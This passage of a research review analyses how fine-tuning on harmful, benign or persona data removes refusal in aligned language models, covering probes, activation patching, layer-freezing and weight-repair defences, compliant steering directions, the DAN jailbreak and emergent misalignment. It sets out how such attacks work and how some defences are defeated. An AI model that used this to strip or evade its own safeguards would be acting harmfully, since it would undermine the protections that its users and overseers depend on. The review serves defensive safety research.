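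The token position being read also matters. Cao and colleagues point out that the frozen probe in this experiment reads the template's last token, the position that reflects refusal. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the request's last token, by checking whether the model's internal state there was closer to its states for harmful requests it refuses or for harmless requests it accepts. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on this measure. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues say it also had little effect on the models' internal refusal signal, but in the published abstract they make the claim only for harmfulness. The narrower claim is easier to reconcile with the shifted scores at the template's last token.

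In Llama-2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, so a state that moves along the refusal direction moves only about a tenth as far along the harmfulness direction. This helps explain how harmful training could change the refusal signal a great deal while barely affecting the harmfulness signal.

It would be wrong, on this evidence, to say that harmful examples destroy a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. The signal at the request's last token is nearly intact, and even at the template's last token the ranking mostly survives. (Benign training leaves a similar contrast between the two positions.)

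But Lee and colleagues' results give some support to Leong and colleagues' observation that the signal fades in the upper layers. When Lee and colleagues reset the probe's threshold using only harmless requests, its accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.81–0.89 at layer 9 to 0.72–0.74 at layer 24. In OLMo-2-7B it fell from 0.96–0.97 to 0.63–0.70 over the same layers. The new threshold was set to flag about 5% of harmless requests, so at layer 24 of OLMo-2-7B the probe missed roughly half of the harmful ones. Accuracy doesn't fall with depth in the aligned models, so the fading comes from the fine-tuning. A threshold chosen using the true labels gives higher accuracy, so much of the information remains even in the upper layers.

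### Patching at every step of the answer

Probes can't show which of the changes caused the model to stop refusing, so Lee and colleagues ran the aligned and fine-tuned models side by side on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's whole state with the aligned model's, first at every position of the prompt and then for each new token of the answer. The fine-tuned model's upper layers produced the next token, which both models then received as input.

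Patching at every step matters because fine-tuned models often abandon a refusal partway through, as Leong and colleagues found. A patch on the prompt alone could produce "Sorry", but the fine-tuned layers would then generate the rest of the answer unpatched.

With the whole state replaced throughout, the fine-tuned model's lower layers no longer affect the answer at all. The procedure is equivalent to building a hybrid, with the aligned model's layers up to layer *ℓ* and the fine-tuned model's layers above it:

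$$\text{output} = F_{>\ell}\big(A_{\le \ell}(x)\big)$$

Here *A* is the aligned model, *F* is the fine-tuned model, and *x* is the text so far. The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which the hybrid recovers at least half of the possible refusal.

Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B after a hundred harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15 and at least 90% at layer 18, which was close to the aligned model's own rate. In this model, fine-tuning's changes to layers 13 to 31 were therefore enough to remove refusal, but its changes to layers 16 to 31 were not. Refusal also recovered about halfway up in Tulu and both OLMo models, but about 65% of the way up in Qwen and 81% in Yi. The recovery point was earlier after very few examples (layer 12 in Llama after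 five), and on average it did not change between 50 and 100 examples.

The researchers tested whether any foreign state, inserted deep enough, would make a model refuse. They copied states from the aligned model as it read a different request. When that request was harmless, refusal never rose above 10%. When it was harmful, refusal in Llama reached about half at layers 18 to 23 and at least 90% at layer 27. It seems that by layer 27 the aligned model's state can trigger refusal of almost any harmful request, whereas in the middle layers the state still has to match the request to some extent.

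Another measurement is evidence against layer 15 being the place where refusal happens. The researchers estimated where each aligned model last writes the refusal direction into the residual stream. This point was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two others. Harmful training also removed more than the refusal direction. Adding the direction back to the fine-tuned Llama restored refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% before that training. Adding it back to Qwen brought refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

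The researchers repeated the patching but kept only the single most important direction of the correction to the states. In OLMo-2-13B, this worked as well as the full patch at layer 22. In Llama and Yi, it recovered between nothing and about two fifths as much as the full patch. The same kind of attack can therefore do nearly one-dimensional damage in one model and much more complicated damage in another.

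### Freezing the layers below the recovery depth

If patching the lower layers restores refusal, protecting those layers during training might preserve it. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating the attack with every layer up to the recovery depth frozen, so training could change only the layers above. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze the first 18 of 32 layers (layers 0 to 17). They stopped at layer 17 because it was the average recovery depth in an earlier set of runs. This also covered the recovery depth of 15 in the runs compared here.

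After training on a hundred harmful examples, Llama refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before training. The other five models refused no more often than Llama after training. Ranges in the table cover the three seeds.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal after training with layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Recovery depth, layers frozen |
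|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 36–40 | 43 |

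Freezing did make the answers less harmful, and by a lot in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of each model instead gave almost none of this benefit, so the effect isn't just due to having fewer weights to train. Many of the answers that Llama Guard accepted fell somewhere between refusing and helping. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and added that doing so "is highly illegal and unethical". The phrase-matching rule doesn't count this as a refusal, but the answer wouldn't help anyone steal data. Counting only refusals would make the freeze look like a complete failure, even though it reduced harmful answers.

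Some of the movement in the recovery depth was inevitable, because the two models are identical below the boundary. Patching there changes nothing, so recovery can only appear higher up. In Tulu and OLMo-2-13B, the new recovery depth was only two or three layers above the boundary, which is little more than this constraint requires. The gap was much larger in Llama, where patching stayed almost useless for another nine layers above the boundary. Freezing layers 0 to 5 in Llama left the recovery depth at 15, but freezing up to layer 23 moved it to 29 or 30.

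They confirmed the late site by patching in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model with frozen layers into the aligned one. At layer 28 of Llama, this cut the aligned model's refusal rate from at least 93% to zero. Patching in states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 78% to 85% at that layer, so inserting another model's states can't by itself explain the drop to zero.

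The same hundred-example attack can therefore remove refusal from Llama by more than one internal route, depending on which layers training can change. This makes it harder to match each kind of training data to a single route. Leong and colleagues located the effect of harmful examples around layers 18 to 23 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but a different training set-up might have produced it elsewhere. When Llama's lower layers are frozen, its states up to layer 17 are identical to those of the aligned model, so any signal they carry is intact and the failure must occur later. In this respect it resembles the identity-shifted model, though no one appears to have compared the two directly.

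Restricting training to even fewer layers showed that some models can stop using refusal phrases without complying with harmful requests. Training only the lowest four layers on a hundred harmful examples left refusal at 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Training only the top four also removed most refusals in every model except OLMo-2-13B. But in Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen, most of the answers were not harmful, and in Qwen at most 2% were unsafe. In those three models, changing the last few layers can apparently suppress the words of a refusal without making the model give harmful help. Comparing attacks only by the first words of answers could miss this difference.

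### Where freezing does help

Freezing works much better when the attack uses only a few harmful examples. The next table shows the share of harmful requests refused after small attacks. The last column is the control, in which the researchers froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
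| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The protection is clear in Llama and OLMo-2-7B and partial in Tulu and Qwen. In Yi, freezing layers at the other end of the model helped nearly as much, so the choice of layers may not matter there. OLMo-2-13B is missing because five or ten examples did not reliably remove its refusal. In Llama, freezing still worked at ten examples but had failed by 25.

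A company offering fine-tuning is more likely to see a few harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on sets of 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% with nothing frozen. It also learned most of the intended task, as measured by how well it predicted new reference answers. When 15% of the examples were harmful, the model refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests, even with those layers frozen.

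Five percent of a 100-example set is five harmful examples, so this test is nearly the same as the small attack with harmless data added. The experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of harmful examples matters more. In a customer's set of 10,000 examples, 5% would be 500 harmful ones, five times the most the researchers tried in any run. They recommend freezing layers only against accidental contamination, since a deliberate attacker can choose the proportion of harmful examples.

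### The published defence and the data it faced

The idea of freezing layers for safety came from Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*. They identified a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of aligned models that seems crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Their defence keeps those layers fixed during fine-tuning and lets the others change. They described the threat as fine-tuning on ordinary data or on non-malicious backdoor data, which trains a model to react to a planted cue. In the abstract of the later conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, they referred more generally to "fine-tuning attacks", so a reader might expect the defence to protect against harmful examples too.

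Their evaluation did not include fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Lee and colleagues ran that test on the four models with published safety layers. With those layers frozen, refusal fell from at least 92% before training to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide block of higher layers gave much the same result. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the higher block preserved slightly more refusal, at 5% to 14% compared with 0% to 10% for the safety layers.

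The defence seems to work against fine-tuning on ordinary data and fail against fine-tuning on harmful data, but this doesn't show that the two break refusal by different routes. Ordinary data does less damage, and the experiments with few examples show that a freeze can hold against a weak attack and fail against a stronger one of the same kind. Lee and colleagues also did not rerun the published defence on ordinary data. A better test would compare benign and harmful training sets that remove about the same amount of refusal when nothing is frozen, and check whether freezing the safety layers helps more with one than with the other.

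### Repairing the weights afterwards

A provider who holds both the original and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other and look for the harmful part of the difference. For any one weight matrix, the change can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

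Each piece responds to one input direction, **v**, and writes along one output direction, **u**, with a strength given by its singular value *σ*. The LoRA runs described here allowed at most 16 pieces per matrix. Lee and colleagues deleted the two largest pieces from every matrix that training had changed.

After short fine-tunes that changed only the attention blocks, deleting the two largest pieces of the update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in the four models tested, for every number of harmful examples that had removed it. Across a dozen of these runs, the repaired models wrongly refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on average. Deleting two random pieces never brought refusal above 26%, but that control is weaker than it looks because the two largest pieces also make up most of the update (around two thirds in typical Llama runs, measured by squared singular values).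 Deleting them therefore removes much more of the training than deleting two others would.

The repair's success depended on how the model had been trained. When the researchers trained Llama's feed-forward blocks as well as its attention blocks, refusal after the repair fell from 99% of its original level to 74%. Training for eight passes through the data instead of three lowered it to 35%. Both are common choices that a customer might make without trying to evade a defence, and an attacker who knows about the repair can defeat it completely.

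The repair's failures are also hard to predict. The researchers built a warning system from the singular values of 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, but it flagged only three of 14 failures. Ten of the eleven it missed came from ordinary training runs. When harmful and harmless examples were mixed, deleting four pieces restored refusal almost completely in all nine runs, though the smallest number of deletions that would have worked varied between runs.

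Another way to repair the weights uses the base model. Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between the aligned and base weights as an estimate of what safety training changed, and keeps only the part of a fine-tuning update that fits that difference. Lee and colleagues built a similar method for Llama and added a control in which they shrank the whole update to the same size without changing its direction. Their method reduced the update to 8% to 17% of its original size, so shrinking alone could plausibly have explained any benefit.

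Shrinking the update explained some of the repair's effect. After five passes of training on both kinds of block, the repaired model refused 88% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 48% to 78% for the model with the shrunken update. After shorter training on the attention blocks alone, the repaired model refused 80% to 94%, compared with 28% to 70%. The estimated safety directions therefore carry information about how to undo ordinary harmful training. But plain shrinking worked just as well as the singular-value repair against attacks designed to evade that repair.

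## How a compliant persona suppresses refusal

Leong and colleagues' identity-shifted Llama-2 complied with harmful requests even though its internal states still carried a clear refusal signal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) proposes a possible explanation, in which the refusal signal forms as usual but a separate representation of the model's persona then determines whether that signal reaches the output.

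The experiments used steering as a proxy for fine-tuning in two aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither model was fine-tuned, so the results don't show whether training on an obedient identity has the same effect.

### Extracting a compliant direction

Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions that call for full, direct answers and eight that call for evasion, and used each as the system prompt for 15 questions. GPT-4o scored the answers, and they kept about 200 of each kind that were coherent and showed the intended behaviour. They then took the model's state at the last token before each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

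$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\text{compliant}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\text{evasive}}$$

Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction the same way, but with different prompts. Zhong and Li also extracted a refusal direction, using 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca.

The term "persona" overstates the result. The evasive instructions explicitly tell the model to refuse, deflect and lecture the user, so the direction runs from instructed refusal to instructed openness. Unlike the identity-shifting examples, the compliant instructions don't give the model a new name or demand absolute obedience. Zhong and Li also extracted directions for eight other traits, such as hostile and patient, but tested only the compliant one on harmful requests, so their experiment doesn't show that personas in general control refusal.

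### Adding the direction at layer 20

Adding the compliant direction to the output of layer 20 at a fixed strength reduced refusal in both models. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

However, only 42% of the steered Llama's answers were harmful, while 56% were "degenerate". Zhong and Li counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't" near the start. They counted any other answer as harmful if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe or a second classifier scored it above 0.5, and they labelled the rest degenerate.

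The paper describes degenerate answers as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the label covers any answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. Even without steering, 26% of Qwen's answers received this label. An aligned model rarely writes gibberish, so many of those answers were probably polite redirections without a listed refusal phrase. In a separate check, both steered models stayed coherent on all 50 harmless questions. The 56% may therefore include many evasive but readable answers. Either way, steering removed refusal phrases far more often than it produced harmful help.

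The experiment also lacks a control that adds a random vector of the same length at layer 20, so some of the drop in Llama could come from adding any vector that large. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which steering aimed at another behaviour altered refusal or weakened safety.

### Why this is not simply refusal in reverse

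At layer 20, the cosine of the angle between the compliant direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. It would be close to −1 if the compliant direction suppressed refusal just by pointing the opposite way, so that adding one cancelled the other.

About 3% of the compliant direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction in Llama, and about 8% in Qwen (each share is the square of the cosine between the two directions). The compliant direction is therefore not simply the refusal direction with its sign flipped. Steering with the compliant direction also had a bigger effect in Llama, where the two directions are less opposed.

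A small share of a large push can still matter, though. Adding a vector of length *s* changes the state's component along the refusal direction by

$$\Delta = s\cos\theta$$

Zhong and Li set *s* to three times a reference length, which moved Llama's states against the refusal direction by about 0.54 of that length and Qwen's by about 0.84. That shift could erase the refusal signal only if the signal at layer 20 is weak enough, and the cosines don't measure its strength. They could have tested this by removing the refusal component from the compliant direction before adding it.

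### Does the persona act after refusal has formed?

Zhong and Li located the effect by adding the compliant direction at layer 20 and removing it at various layers. They removed it with the same projection that Arditi and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction. In other runs, they kept the compliant direction and also added the refusal direction.

| With the compliant direction added at layer 20 | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: neither | Qwen: refused |
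|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |
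| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| *No steering at all, for comparison* | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |

Removing the direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, but it only undid the addition just made at that layer, so refusal was bound to return. Removing it at layer 18 was bound to fail because the addition comes two layers later. These two results therefore give almost no evidence about where the persona acts, though Zhong and Li treat the recovery at layer 20 as strong evidence that the persona controls refusal late in the model.

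Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 brought refusal back to 85.9% in Llama, even though two further layers had processed the added direction by then and could have changed the state in ways that the projection can't undo. Most of the effect therefore still depended on the compliant direction itself. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of the lost refusal in Llama and a sixth in Qwen. The layers in between had apparently turned the added direction into other changes that prevent refusal, although they may also have rotated the compliant component so that the projection missed part of it.

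The random direction is a weak control for these removals. It is nearly perpendicular to the compliant direction, so removing it leaves almost all of the added vector in place.

Adding the refusal direction gives less clear evidence. Zhong and Li argue that the persona must act after the refusal signal forms, because adding the direction early fails and adding it late works. But early addition seems to have caused a separate problem. Llama Guard classified 98% of Llama's answers in that run as unsafe, while a GPT-4o judge found almost no harmful information in them (an average of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 3). Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 brought Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, but also adding the refusal direction early cut it to 31.9%. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may fail for separate reasons, and base their claim on the removal experiments instead.

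The late additions show that the layers above 22 can still turn a refusal signal into a refusal while the compliant push is present. The added signal may have been strong enough to overcome a block on expressing refusal, or the push may equally have weakened the original signal before layer 22. Measuring the refusal signal in the steered model at layers 21 to 24 would help distinguish these explanations.

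In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found that patching in the aligned model's state at layer 18 was enough to restore refusal after harmful training. This makes the proposed timing plausible, because much of what refusal needs is in place before layer 20. But Zhong and Li added their vector at layer 20, so it could only affect later layers. A persona that comes from a system prompt or from training can influence the model from much earlier layers.

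A persona set by a prompt does seem to interfere with refusal sooner. *HARC* (2026) examined DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without restrictions. While the model processed the prompt, the refusal signal was already weak, though the harmfulness signal was intact. Both signals became strong during the answer, too late to change its course. In this case, the persona seems to keep the refusal signal from forming in time, rather than only blocking its expression later.

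### Persona vectors, the assistant axis and persona features

Zhong and Li adapted their method from work on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can extract one from a written description of the trait alone. Researchers can use it to monitor the trait, steer the model, or counter unwanted changes during fine-tuning.

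In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general direction. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged each model's states over its answers. The assistant axis is the difference between a model's average state as the default assistant and its average across the characters it fully played.

Lu and colleagues tested these models with jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, and the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis produced far fewer harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still answered but suggested something harmless, such as organising a boycott instead of destroying equipment.

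That fits Zhong and Li's finding that the assistant axis is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. The compliant direction points slightly towards the assistant end, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. A model can therefore become more compliant without moving away from its assistant persona. The identity-shifting examples, however, train the model to deny being ChatGPT or an AI language model, so they might move it more along the assistant axis than along the compliant direction.

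Distance from the assistant persona only partly predicts whether a model will behave harmfully. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave a harmful answer. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

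Persona features come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after such training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each state into a small number of active features, many of them interpretable. One feature that became more active responds to text by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign a persona. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

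In the same study, OpenAI's researchers repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't depend on losing refusal, though a persona change could still suppress refusal in models that have it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar changes in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Training can thus alter the representation of identity even when the data never mentions the model's name. Finding such a change after identity-shifting training would therefore not show that this training breaks safety through a unique route.

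### What training on a persona changes

The personas that training produces can be shallow. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters. It then used probes to check whether the models had come to represent the characters' false beliefs as true, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible aether carries light. On the paper's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

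Persona fine-tuning made the models adopt new identities almost perfectly, but it raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28. The misaligned model was also more likely to defend a false claim it had just made when challenged, doing so 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the persona models.

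Leong and colleagues' probe showed a similar contrast between an identity change and harmful examples. But a probe for truth doesn't measure harmfulness or refusal, and emergent misalignment comes from training on bad advice or code rather than on compliance with harmful requests. The persona models also kept their persona system prompt during testing, while Leong and colleagues removed theirs.

How deep the change goes also depends on how the persona is trained. Sturgeon and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, training models on a written account of a character's values and on self-reflection in that character's voice. Those models defended the characters' false beliefs 62% of the time, and probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. Fine-tuning on ten identity-shifting examples is closer to light persona training, so a shallow change seems more likely, but nobody appears to have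 tested this.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tracked a persona direction and the refusal direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on either insecure or secure code. Training the instruction-tuned version on secure code moved its states further against the refusal direction (−5.3 units) than training on insecure code did (−2.4). But only LoRA training on insecure code produced broad misalignment and clearly moved the model towards the misaligned persona. Harmless training can therefore shift a model along the refusal direction without activating this persona. These measurements come from answers to open-ended questions, so they don't show how often the models would refuse harmful requests.

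The training method mattered as much as the data. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the same insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment and moved the model away from the persona direction. On a second set of texts, LoRA also moved the instruction-tuned model slightly away from that direction, but less than full fine-tuning did. These results, like Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments, make it hard to assign one internal route to each kind of training data.

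Fine-tuning a model to play a character can also weaken refusal even if the character isn't openly obedient or malicious. According to *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), models fine-tuned for role-play became less safe whether they played Stephen Hawking or Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. These results are about behaviour, though, so the drop in safety could have the same cause as the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

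Tang and colleagues found that a servile character isn't the most damaging one. They fine-tuned three models on either sycophantic or confidently invented answers, then measured attack success rates on the HarmBench test.

| Model | After sycophancy training | After hallucination training | Hallucination vector added during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72% | 4% |
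| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91% | 6% |

If servility were what weakens refusal, sycophancy training should have done the most damage. It did much less than training on invented facts. The last column shows what happened when they added the hallucination persona vector at its highest strength during training and took it away for testing, so that training had less need to shift the model in that direction. The models kept most of their tendency to hallucinate, at 70% or more on the trait score, but regained much of their refusal. (Whether this makes a good defence is a separate question.)

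That is some of the most direct evidence that a persona direction is tied to how training weakens refusal. It isn't conclusive, because each result comes from a single run, with no random vector for comparison. Removing a vector that was present throughout training also amounts to steering the finished model in the opposite direction, which might increase refusal regardless of what the model learned.

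### The missing test on identity-shifting data

No published study appears to have measured whether identity-shifting fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector, the assistant axis or Zhong and Li's compliant direction. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer ordinary questions, such as ones about health, in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. In Qwen, training examples that pushed the model's states further along the evil persona vector led to more evil behaviour after training.

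The evil character also made the models much easier to jailbreak. With prompts that suited the character, attacks succeeded 76% of the time on the fine-tuned Llama and 81% on the fine-tuned Qwen, compared with 1% and 0% before fine-tuning. The evil vector was strongly active when these attacks succeeded, but stayed near its baseline when the models received a harmful request directly and the attack failed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't remove the vector to see whether refusal returned. Their sycophantic data, meant to elicit "servile agreement with the user", is closer to the obedient agent, but their main internal analysis covers only the evil character.

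*DataShield* (2026) found that benign instruction training moved models' internal states along a compliance direction, while harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable. If identity-shifting training did the same, the two kinds of training would look alike on this measure, even though only one gives the model a new identity. *Objective Matters* (2026) found little sign of a new persona after benign training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems barely changed its scores for narcissism and other dark traits at small and medium amounts of training.

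A test on identity-shifting data would also need to separate the effects of two kinds of examples, because only half of Qi and colleagues' ten examples are about identity, while the other half teach a fixed opening phrase. Researchers could train one model on each half, using versions long enough to weaken refusal, and measure how far each model moves along a direction from the default assistant to the obedient agent. They could then remove that direction from both models and from a third trained on harmful examples. If refusal returned only in the model trained on the new identity, that would be good evidence for a separate persona route. If the fixed openings alone weakened refusal just as much, the persona might contribute little to the loss of refusal.

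## What benign fine-tuning leaves intact in 138 models

Benign fine-tuning involves no harmful requests and no new identity, so it is less obvious why it should weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model might forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested whether this means the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, a probe fitted on the aligned model should fail on the fine-tuned one.

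The 138 fine-tuned models come from eight aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and four Qwen3 models. Training each of the eight with LoRA on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, produced 120 versions. Updating all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the datasets produced the other 18. Each run was short, with 200 training steps and 1,600 examples.

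Every version then answered 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of answers classified as compliance. A second judge from a different model family agreed on 98% of the answers. Cao and colleagues count a fine-tune as weakening refusal if it raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 did.

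### General instructions did most of the damage

The type of data mattered a lot. The table covers the LoRA versions of seven of the models, with 21 runs per dataset.

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
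| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3 of 21 | 0 points |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −1 point |

The eighth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only some of its weights for each token. It followed the same pattern, with weaker refusal after all nine runs on instructions but after none of the six on maths or medical questions. Updating all the weights did more damage than LoRA, raising harmful compliance to between 41% and 84%. Changing only the random seed could change harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

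The contrast between instruction-style and task-style data comes from Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*. Instruction-style data consists of open-ended requests with no single right answer, while task-style data has answers that can be marked right or wrong. They trained Llama-2-7B on seven task-style datasets, including GSM8K, and found that ordinary use of the data was unlikely to produce a harmful model. Rewriting the same questions as instructions with full answers, or putting them in an obedient-agent format, made the models more harmful. The subject matter alone therefore doesn't make maths data safe. Similarly, Code-Alpaca covers only programming but still weakened refusal in most runs.

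All three of the damaging GSM8K runs were on OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Longer training can also make maths data harmful. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes through GSM8K, and the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 51%. By comparison, Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples, less than a quarter of one pass. Most of Du and colleagues' tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. On plain AdvBench requests, the average harmfulness score rose only from 1.03 to 1.87 out of 5, compared with 1.01 to 3.99 on one of the jailbreak sets. Maths training may therefore leave a model that refuses direct requests but is much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

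### Measuring how much of the distinction remains

Cao and colleagues fitted a probe on each aligned model, for every layer, at both the request's last token and the template's last token. They then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned versions. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly at both positions, so AUROC could barely show a change. The researchers therefore measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

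$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the probe's average score for each group, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. At a retention of 1, the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did in the aligned model, and at 0.5 the groups are half as far apart relative to their spread. Each version's retention is the median over its layers between 50% and 95% of the model's depth.

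At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusal, the states at that position moved by a median of about half the distance between the aligned model's averages for harmful and harmless requests. But harmful and harmless requests remained just as well separated along the direction that the probe measures.

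At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had held. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had stayed where they were. In the weakened models, the gap between the two average scores shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size. The spread also grew by a factor of 1.30, because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, so these two changes account for nearly all of the drop in retention.

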